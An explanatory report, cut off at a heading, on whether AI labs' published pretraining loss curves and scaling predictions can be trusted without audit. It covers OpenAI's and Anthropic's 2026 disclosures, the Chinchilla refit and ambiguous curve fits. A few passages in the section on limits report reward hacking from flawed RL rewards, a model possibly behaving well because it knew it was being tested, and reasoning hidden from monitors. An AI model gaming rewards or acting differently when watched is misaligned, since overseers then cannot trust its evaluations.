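# Can AI labs' published scaling predictions be trusted without an independent audit of their research data and finances?

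## Scaling predictions and the loss curves that labs have published

A scaling prediction is a forecast of how good a larger or later AI model will be, made by extending a trend from smaller or earlier models. Labs, the companies that build the most capable models, rely on these forecasts when deciding how much to spend on the next model, and they publish a few of them. Investors, legislators and rival labs treat the published curves as evidence of how AI will progress, though hardly anyone outside the lab that produced a curve can see the measurements behind it.

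Most such forecasts centre on a model's loss after the first stage of training. Labs usually keep this figure secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. But in November and December 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, each published loss figures for models going back more than three years. The two companies then disagreed publicly about what the figures were useful for.

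### Loss, perplexity and compute

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Post-training consists largely of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards the model for solving problems, writing working code or behaving as a good assistant should.

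A training run is one execution of training, whether for a small pilot or a full frontier model. Its compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Pretraining loss is the base model's average error in predicting the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities assigned this way to every token in the test text. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions.

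Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives about 6.7. A perplexity of 7.4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity", the term OpenAI prefers, is another name for the loss.

The test has to use held-out text, which the developer kept out of training. Otherwise a model could score well by memorising the text. The loss depends heavily on which text is used, because computer code, for example, is more predictable than conversation. It also depends heavily on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because the loss is an average per token, so readers need to know both the text and the tokenizer to interpret a loss figure.

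### The scaling law

When developers train a series of models by the same recipe with more and more compute, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. In its simplest form it relates loss to compute alone:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss that a run with compute C should reach. E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but no amount of scaling would lower, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the part of the loss that more compute can reduce. A sets its size and α sets how quickly it shrinks. With α at 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies this part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Plotting the loss minus E against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α, which forecasters extend to predict the loss of larger runs.

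How far developers can safely extend a loss curve depends heavily on E, the loss floor, which no one observes directly. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.05 and a run has ended at a loss of 2.0. Getting down to 1.9 takes about 8 times the compute if the floor is 1.0, but about 315 times if it is 1.6. Real fits also have their own errors. The formula describes only one training recipe, so a developer who changes the model's architecture or cleans up the training data moves to a different curve with its own A and perhaps its own α.

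### Three claims that need different evidence

People who appeal to scaling laws tend to run together three claims.

The narrowest scaling prediction is a loss forecast. A developer trains several small models, fits a scaling formula to their losses, and calculates the loss that a much larger run, differing only in scale, should reach. If the developer recorded the forecast before the large run, anyone with the result can check whether it was right.

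A capability forecast uses loss or compute to predict what a model will be able to do, such as pass a programming test or prove a theorem. It depends on both the scaling law and the relation between how well a model predicts text and how well it performs tasks, which is looser than the scaling law.

Another kind of prediction, the calendar trend, plots results against dates and extends the line. In one example, *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score on it grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A calendar trend doesn't explain why the line should continue. It summarises the results of the past few years' mixture of money, chips, ideas and staff, and it holds for as long as that mixture does.

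Forecasters can chain predictions together. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Apollo Research, 2025) uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. It then uses the predicted rating to predict the model's scores on tests of programming, hacking and AI research, so an error in the predicted rating carries over into the predicted scores.

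### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a short essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is built around one chart. The vertical axis shows the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, and the horizontal axis, as Raschka describes it, shows the date of release or evaluation. OpenAI scored every model on the same fixed set of text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra and Denain (2026) count 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards.

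Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both labs' disclosures, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. These losses correspond to perplexities from about 2.7 down to 2.1. The values are low because the text is code.

Pachocki did not publish each model's compute, parameter count or training data. The test text is private. OpenAI chose which 13 models to plot, and outsiders have no list of runs to compare them with.

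Outsiders can still analyse the published numbers. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's own MAI-2 Base model scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. His statement appears in the blogger thezvi's survey of reactions, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft used the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission, so the comparison is direct. It establishes that a second company has run the test, but it does not confirm any of OpenAI's 13 values. Suleyman called the access a special case.

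Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's measurements without the text and the base models. They also cannot verify that near-copies of the test code stayed out of the training data, which is a real worry because engineers reuse each other's code. thezvi notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out.

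Some readers also worry that the chart doesn't correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In an invented example, the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one cuts it into 900. GPT-4, at 0.91 per token, has a total loss of 910 on the file, and GPT-4o, at 0.904 per token, has a total of about 814. The real improvement is over 10%, but the per-token figures show less than 1%. An uncorrected chart would therefore make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, and the bend in 2026 sharper. For comparisons between labs, Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the file and doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

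None of this shows that the figures are wrong, and there are decent reasons to believe them. Publishing them gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. The curve is also unflattering in places. On thezvi's reading, GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4 in pretraining, despite coming nearly three years later. A company that wanted only to impress could have started the chart later. Pachocki also writes that OpenAI relies on the internal codebase more than any other test to judge its own progress, so a misleading number would distort OpenAI's own view of that progress.

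### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, answered on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) plots Anthropic's loss over time alongside OpenAI's. It also plots capability, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The table gives some of the values that 机器之心 reported.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
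|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
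| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses in the upper half of the table cannot be compared with those in the lower half. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Claude's loss of 0.225 does not mean it is three times better than GPT-6.2 Astra at anything. The capability scores are on a common scale, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

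Anthropic's series begins with Claude 1, at 0.313 in March 2023, and ends with three unreleased, unnamed models. Kaplan says that the one with the lowest loss is the strongest model Anthropic now uses internally. Outsiders are in much the same position as with OpenAI, except that no other company has run Anthropic's test as Microsoft ran OpenAI's. Anyone can run public benchmarks on the released Claude models. The chart's new information is about the three unreleased ones, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word for their losses and capability scores.

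机器之心 described the curve as turning sharply steeper in 2026, but that depends largely on models that only Anthropic has seen. The loss fell by an average of about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. It then fell at almost the same rate, about 0.022 a year, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the latest released model. If the unreleased November model is used instead of Fable 5.2, the rate is 0.043 a year, about double. A different starting point would change the ratio.

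### Loss against date and loss against compute

Both labs plotted loss against time, but the scaling law relates loss to compute. A reader who mistakes either chart for a plot of the scaling law will draw the wrong conclusion.

A lab can lower its loss by raising training compute (C in the formula), which moves it along the existing curve, or by finding a better recipe, which moves it to a lower curve. The two look identical on a chart with dates on the horizontal axis. Raschka, who welcomed OpenAI's disclosure as rare transparency, asked for the same plot with training FLOP on that axis, which would make them much easier to tell apart.

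Later models also don't always use more compute. GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*; on the old trend it would have needed around 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since written that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less. Kaplan says this is because better algorithms now produce most of the gains, to the point where a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. If he is right, Anthropic's curve mostly reflects changes in training recipes, and a forecaster can't extend it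 by putting a larger C into a formula.

Release dates also pose a smaller problem, because they are business decisions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. On a curve where seven months separate one rate of progress from another, a four-month delay can shift the point where the rate appears to change.

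Pachocki attributes the bend in OpenAI's curve mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI systems helping with the work, though he says they made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks that public information accounts for most of the bend. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and scaled up quickly on hardware it already had. gw offers this as the hypothesis that other explanations should have to beat, and does not claim to know it is true.

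A speed-up that comes from a backlog will end when the backlog runs out, but one that comes from AI doing the research might be self-reinforcing. If the pace since February 2026 continues from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the pace of the years before, reaching those losses would take about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years. Readers can't determine from the published data which pace to assume, and Cotra and Denain ask for more data.

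The two charts show only the loss the labs measured, with no forecasts to compare it against, so readers cannot check how accurate the labs' predictions were. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and there is no reason to think he is wrong about his own company's practice.

### The argument over limits

Beyond transparency, Pachocki wants labs to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to cross each limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

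Pachocki's case for basing the limits on perplexity starts with its record of tracking what models can do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason productively in steps, and models with a perplexity below 0.8 brought what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began solving open mathematical problems that the company had been posing for over a year. Benchmarks that suited GPT-2 were largely used up by the time of GPT-4, but perplexity has stayed informative, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It would also reflect the development that worries Pachocki most, a rapid series of AI-made advances in pretraining, which he thinks is conceivable as soon as 2027.

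From this he draws a forecast: more transformative capabilities should appear as models enter the window between 0.68 and 0.70. It is a capability forecast, and a peculiar one, because he says in the same passage that he does not know what the capabilities will be. He also grants that nobody could have said in advance which abilities would arrive at which loss. It is hard to see what result would count against a prediction of this form. (The window happens to sit on a loss of 0.693, where perplexity is exactly 2, but neither the formula nor the history attaches any significance to that.)

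Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Labs use different test data, so their results are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Advances outside pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning, do not lower it. The floor, E, is also unknown, and as models approach it the gains in perplexity will shrink, though he expects each gain to mean more.

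Kaplan agrees that labs need shared measures and that AI must not end up improving itself without human oversight. But he objects to basing a limit on loss, and raises three drawbacks.

Loss does not reflect the capability that models gain from RL. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their capability scores climb from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but a lower score, so a limit on loss that stopped GPT-4.5 would have let the more capable o3 through. The three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern. The unreleased August model also has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores slightly worse. Pachocki had already conceded the principle, and Kaplan's figures show the size of the effect. The figures also partly support Pachocki, because the large drops in loss in the table come with large rises in capability. Loss fails mainly at ranking models whose pretraining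 is similar but whose later training differs greatly.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to steer it. A lab facing a cap could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a secondary training objective, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. After RL, the finished model would be just as good, and customers don't pay for pretraining loss. Making a capability score look worse is harder, because the lab has to degrade the product or lie.

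Kaplan's remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards smaller base models with heavier RL, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a flaw in the rewards of one can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan cites misalignment ratings from automated audits of four recent Claude models as evidence that bigger base models may be safer. The ratings fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary. It is also weak, because Fable 5.2 was the model most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it.

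He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of capability after training, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside assessors working inside the lab, known as embedded evaluators, would test the unreleased models.

### Self-attestation and the people who act on it

A claim is self-attested when its only support is the word of the party that makes it. Nearly every number in this exchange is self-attested. A self-attested claim can be true, but nobody else has a way to check it.

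Tech Trenches gives a clear example from the same weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin, so Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the plan and the delay. Tech Trenches reasonably accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes a signed filing more credible than a post, though it is still the company's own account.

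Investors are the most obvious audience. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The price of such shares depends in part on how much investors expect the models to improve. Securities law can also discourage disclosure. thezvi thought Anthropic might have to hold back its loss curve until its post-listing quiet period ended on 14 December, because investors could ask why the number had been missing from the prospectus and challenge every choice behind it. Kaplan published on 4 December, ten days before the quiet period ended.

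Legislators act on these claims too. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models fall under 10^26 is a strong argument for that change, but Anthropic holds the records that would confirm it. Amodei has also asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

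The labs themselves are the third audience, since each would have to decide whether to slow down based on its rivals' figures. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff for a report in November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's admission that Anthropic redacted a lot of that report and that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

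The likely bias in a doubtful number also depends on its audience. A lab has a reason to make its loss look low when it is raising money, but would have a reason to make it look high under a shared limit of the kind Pachocki proposes.

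## Refitting a published curve

OpenAI and Anthropic plotted their losses against dates and left out the compute, so outsiders can't fit a scaling law to them. Older papers included more information. In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published a scaling law with a scatter plot of the training runs behind it. Two years later, four researchers at Epoch AI recovered the data from the plot and refitted the law. They found that some of DeepMind's numbers were wrong, and DeepMind's researchers agreed.

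### What a refit involves

An outsider first recovers each run's model size, training data and final loss from a table or figure. They then fit the lab's own formula to those points and compare the resulting parameters with the published ones. To see which parameters describe the runs better, they check the residuals, which are the gaps between the measured losses and the losses the formula predicts. The residuals of a good fit scatter evenly around zero, rather than falling mostly on one side or drifting as the models get larger.

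An outsider can also check whether the lab's stated uncertainty is possible given the number of runs. The error on a fitted parameter shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many runs. A lab that claims great precision from a few hundred runs has probably made a mistake.

DeepMind's formula splits the compute in the simple scaling law into two parts:

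L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and E is again the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Training takes roughly 6·N·D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text, and the formula gives the best split.

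### DeepMind's three estimates

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models to find that split. They estimated it in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text. Second, they fixed the compute budget, varied the model size, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the formula above to the final losses.

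"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) concluded that developers should double the training text whenever they double a model's size. Most large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To test the idea, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed larger models that had used similar compute.

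The third estimate was inconsistent with the other two. Its fitted coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which on Chinchilla's compute budget would have meant a model of about 37 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. A reader could have found the inconsistency by arithmetic from the numbers in the paper.

### Epoch's re-analysis

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate the third estimate using a scatter plot from DeepMind's paper. Each dot represents one model. Its height gives the model's size, its horizontal position gives the compute, and its colour gives the loss. The PDF stored the plot as vector graphics, which preserved the coordinates and exact colour of every dot, so the researchers could recover the data for 245 runs. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

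They set aside five runs with unexplained high losses, all of which had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. They then fitted the formula to the other 240 by DeepMind's procedure, which runs the search from 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result. To see how much the answer varied, they used bootstrapping, which meant drawing 240 points at random from the 240, allowing repeats, and refitting the formula, 4,000 times over.

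The refit gave different values from DeepMind's for two parameters. The irreducible loss E was 1.82, compared with DeepMind's 1.69, and the data exponent β was 0.366, compared with 0.285. Each gap is about four standard errors. The residuals from DeepMind's published formula were not centred on zero, and the refitted formula fit 90% of the runs better.

DeepMind also reported a strangely narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that governs how fast the best model size grows with compute. Epoch's interval was about 50 times as wide. Narrowing it to match DeepMind's would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, about 600,000 in total, and DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500.

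After the first version of Epoch's paper appeared in April 2024, the researchers identified two causes of the gap in how well the two formulas fitted the runs. One was that DeepMind's paper rounded β to 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. The formula raises a number of around 100 billion to this power, so the missing digits change the data term by about 13%. Restoring them closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap.

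The other was a fault in the fitting. An optimizer adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the fitting error, and stops when the improvement falls below a set threshold. DeepMind had averaged the error over its runs instead of adding it up, which made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before it reached the best parameters. It also stopped early in each bootstrap refit, so the answers barely moved from their starting point and the uncertainty looked tiny. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on DeepMind's paper, publicly confirmed this explanation within a month.

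The refitted formula gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's first two estimates and the model it built. So DeepMind's main conclusion held, and the correction removed a contradiction from its paper. Besiroglu and colleagues cite similar results from Google's PaLM 2 team and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, though DeepSeek found that better data lowers the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters.

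A forecaster who relied on the printed formula would have fared worse. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the predicted loss is 1.79 with DeepMind's unrounded parameters and 1.88 with Epoch's. *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a summary on Epoch's website, lists work that had used the faulty values, including a study of how to balance training costs against running costs, an estimate of the carbon footprint of training, a widely read blog post about running out of training data, and several of Epoch's own analyses.

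### A disputed axis

Eleven days after Epoch published the first version of its reconstruction, Shape of Code's blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) repeated the extraction from the original PDF. Its compute values matched Epoch's to five decimal places, but its model sizes differed by about 10%. The plot's vertical axis has no tick marks, so Epoch had inferred the scale from the positions of the printed labels and an estimate of their characters' height. The blogger concluded that the height estimate was off.

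The blogger's correction assumed that a dashed line was at exactly 40 billion parameters. Epoch's researchers replied that it was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, and a neighbouring plot put it at 39.554 billion. The blogger acknowledged that this difference could explain the 10% gap, but the post still presents its own values as the corrected ones. The coordinates printed in the post support Epoch's reading, because Epoch's axis positions are evenly spaced for each factor of ten and put the line at 39.55 billion. Epoch therefore probably did not make the reported error.

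It made little difference to the refit, as the table shows. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Shape of Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.80 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) | 370.2 (148.3) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.33 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) | 2,399 (1,152) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.37 (0.02) |

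The parameter counts in DeepMind's original paper are also ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds three possible readings, which differ by up to 15.2%, but the choice between them hardly changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters. When the researchers deliberately distorted the counts, additive and systematic errors affected the results most, but the main findings held even under sizeable distortions.

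DeepMind could have made most of this work unnecessary by releasing a table of a few hundred rows. Outsiders would have had exact losses for all of the 400-odd runs instead of data for only 245, and would not have had to argue about the position of a dashed line. If DeepMind had also released the fitting code, someone could have found the optimizer fault in 2022, before other researchers had used the results for two years.

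### Why OpenAI's 2020 law disagreed

DeepMind's paper overturned a scaling law published by OpenAI in 2020. The OpenAI team, led by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, had concluded that most extra compute should go into bigger models and little into more text. The two results differ in the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, where N is the best model size and C is compute. DeepMind put a at about 0.5, so the best model for 100 times the compute is 10 times as large. OpenAI's data gave 0.88, which makes it nearly 60 times as large.

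Both teams had measured real models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues found out why the two teams disagreed by reproducing OpenAI's method and then changing one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs (*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, 2024). The table shows their results on one of two datasets; results on the other were similar. The last column extends each fitted line to the compute budget DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

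| Method | Exponent a | Best model size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Adding learning-rate decay | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

OpenAI had left the model's last layer out of its compute figures. That layer makes up a larger share of smaller models, so the omission understated compute by roughly 10% for the largest models in the study and 90% for the smallest.

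The warmup is the first part of training, when the developer gradually raises the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. OpenAI gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens. For the smallest models, this was at least as long as their ideal training run, so they needed extra text to complete it.

Kaplan's team at OpenAI also used one batch size throughout, so small models received only a few hundred parameter updates. The team noticed this and tried to correct for it by calculation, which lowered their exponent to 0.73.

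DeepMind was right about the law but wrongly attributed OpenAI's different result to learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate later in training. Adding decay moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final version matched DeepMind's law without any decay.

All three real causes distorted the results for the smallest models most, which changed the slope of the fitted line. The largest compute budget in Porian and colleagues' experiments was about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's, and extrapolating that far with the distorted slope raised the recommended model size from 77 billion parameters to 3 trillion.

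Refitting OpenAI's 2020 points would have returned OpenAI's own exponent without exposing the problem, which was in how the team trained the models and counted their compute. A refit can show whether a formula follows from the points, but checking the points takes new training runs or a detailed account of the old ones. Porian and colleagues released their data, code and trained models, so others can check both the points and the fit.

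### What scaling papers leave out

Few papers are that open. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found 45 that stated a quantified law. Only 28 of the 51 described their curve-fitting method, 19 came with analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or the trained models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, the kind of choice that changed OpenAI's exponent by more than 0.1.

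The number of runs is often small too. Many of the papers don't report how many they used, and most of those that do used fewer than 50 for each law. Only 13 of the papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found that researchers don't agree on how far beyond its data a scaling law stays accurate.

These research papers are meant to let others build on their results. The OpenAI and Anthropic charts from late 2026 disclose even less than most of the papers do.

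### Different curves that fit the same points

Even a complete dataset and a faultless fitting program may not settle a forecast. Take an invented lab that has trained pilot models at between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. Let x be the compute divided by 10^20, and consider two curves:

- Curve A: loss = 1.50 + 1.50·x^(−0.10)
- Curve B: loss = 1.80 + 1.20·x^(−0.134)

| Compute (FLOP) | Curve A | Curve B |
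|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10^21 | 2.691 | 2.681 |
| 10^22 | 2.446 | 2.447 |
| 10^24 | 2.097 | 2.149 |
| 10^26 | 1.877 | 1.988 |

Within the range of the pilot runs, the curves differ by at most 0.01, about the precision with which Epoch could read a loss off DeepMind's plot. A lab with a handful of slightly noisy runs couldn't tell which curve was right. At 10^26 FLOP they differ by about 0.11, with curve A at 1.877 and curve B at 1.988. Curve A reaches 1.988 with about a thirteenth of that compute. A lab on curve B would need about 800 times that compute to reach 1.877.

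A curve with a low floor and a gentle slope looks much like one with a high floor and a steep slope until the models get close to the floor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) makes the more general point that uncertainty about the floor is tied to uncertainty about the other parameters, and that forecast error grows with distance from the pilot runs.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit curves to four real sets of training runs, including Epoch's reconstruction of the Chinchilla data. They then searched for other parameters that matched the runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

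Some of that spread comes from imperfect fitting. The standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest achievable, and a better search would rule out some of the alternatives. But better fitting doesn't always narrow the spread. On an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose that forecasters report the full range of predictions from fits that are almost equally good. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates how good a fit each box could contain, and discards the boxes where even that fit would be too poor. For formulas with three parameters, it can find a guaranteed range in minutes. For DeepMind's five-parameter formula, this needed more computing power than they had, so they found the real-data ranges by an ordinary search, and the true ranges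 could be wider but not narrower. The method also treats each measured loss as exact, although repeating the run with a different random seed would give a slightly different loss.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined that second source of error in *Small-Scale Experiments* by drawing separate samples of 128 runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and fitting a law to each sample. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly. This matters for long-range forecasts because the irreducible loss makes up nearly all of the predicted loss far enough beyond the data.

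The assumption made about the loss floor can reverse a practical decision. The researchers compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models, that differ in where they place a layer that rescales the signals. Extrapolation favoured one version at large scale when each was allowed its own loss floor, but favoured the other when the researchers assumed a common floor. They preferred the version that did better within the range they tested.

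Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about shorter extrapolations. Laws fitted to their small models accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters, provided they had tuned each model's training settings thoroughly. When they tried 4 settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Unlike Porian and colleagues, they found that the way of counting parameters mattered little, but they were judging how well a law predicts loss, while Porian and colleagues were judging how it divides compute between model size and training text.

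A large lab can tune its models thoroughly and do pilot runs closer in size to the final model, so its internal forecasts may be much better than anything an outsider can reconstruct. But a published forecast that shows only a single curve, extended by several orders of magnitude, leaves out most of its uncertainty, even if the lab made it honestly.

A wrong curve is weak evidence of bad faith. DeepMind's mistake contradicted its own better estimates and gained it nothing. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law influenced the size of its own GPT-3, so the error hurt the company itself. But when several curves fit the data equally well, a less scrupulous lab could publish the most flattering one without altering any measurements, and an outsider who refitted the data would find nothing wrong.

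### What a lab would have to release

For a few hundred runs, nearly everything an outsider needs would fit in a spreadsheet and a short program. Labs have a commercial reason to hold some of it back, because the training settings would tell competitors how they build their models. A proper refit would take:

- A table of every run used in the fit, with its parameters, training tokens, compute and final loss to at least three decimal places.
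- The runs that the lab left out of the fit, with the reason for each.
- The rules for counting parameters and compute, including whether they cover the last layer.
- The tokenizer and the held-out text, or at least a precise description of the text, and the point in training at which the lab measured the loss.
- The batch size, warmup, learning-rate schedule and optimizer settings of each run, and the number of settings the lab tried at each model size.
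- Repeats of a few runs with different random seeds, to show how much the loss varies by chance.
- The formula and the fitting code, including the starting points and the rule for stopping.
- The fitted parameters with all their digits, their uncertainties, and the range of forecasts from other curves that fit about as well.
- For a forecast of a particular model, its planned parameters, training tokens and compute.

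## Scoring earlier predictions against results

Scoring a forecast requires only the forecast, its date and the eventual result, whereas a refit needs hundreds of data points that labs rarely release. OpenAI and Meta have each published forecasts for a flagship model together with an account of the results, and in 2026 an open project announced its forecasts before the runs finished. The forecasts of average loss with a reported error mostly came within about 1% of the result. Forecasts of capability have been less consistently accurate.

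### What makes a forecast scoreable

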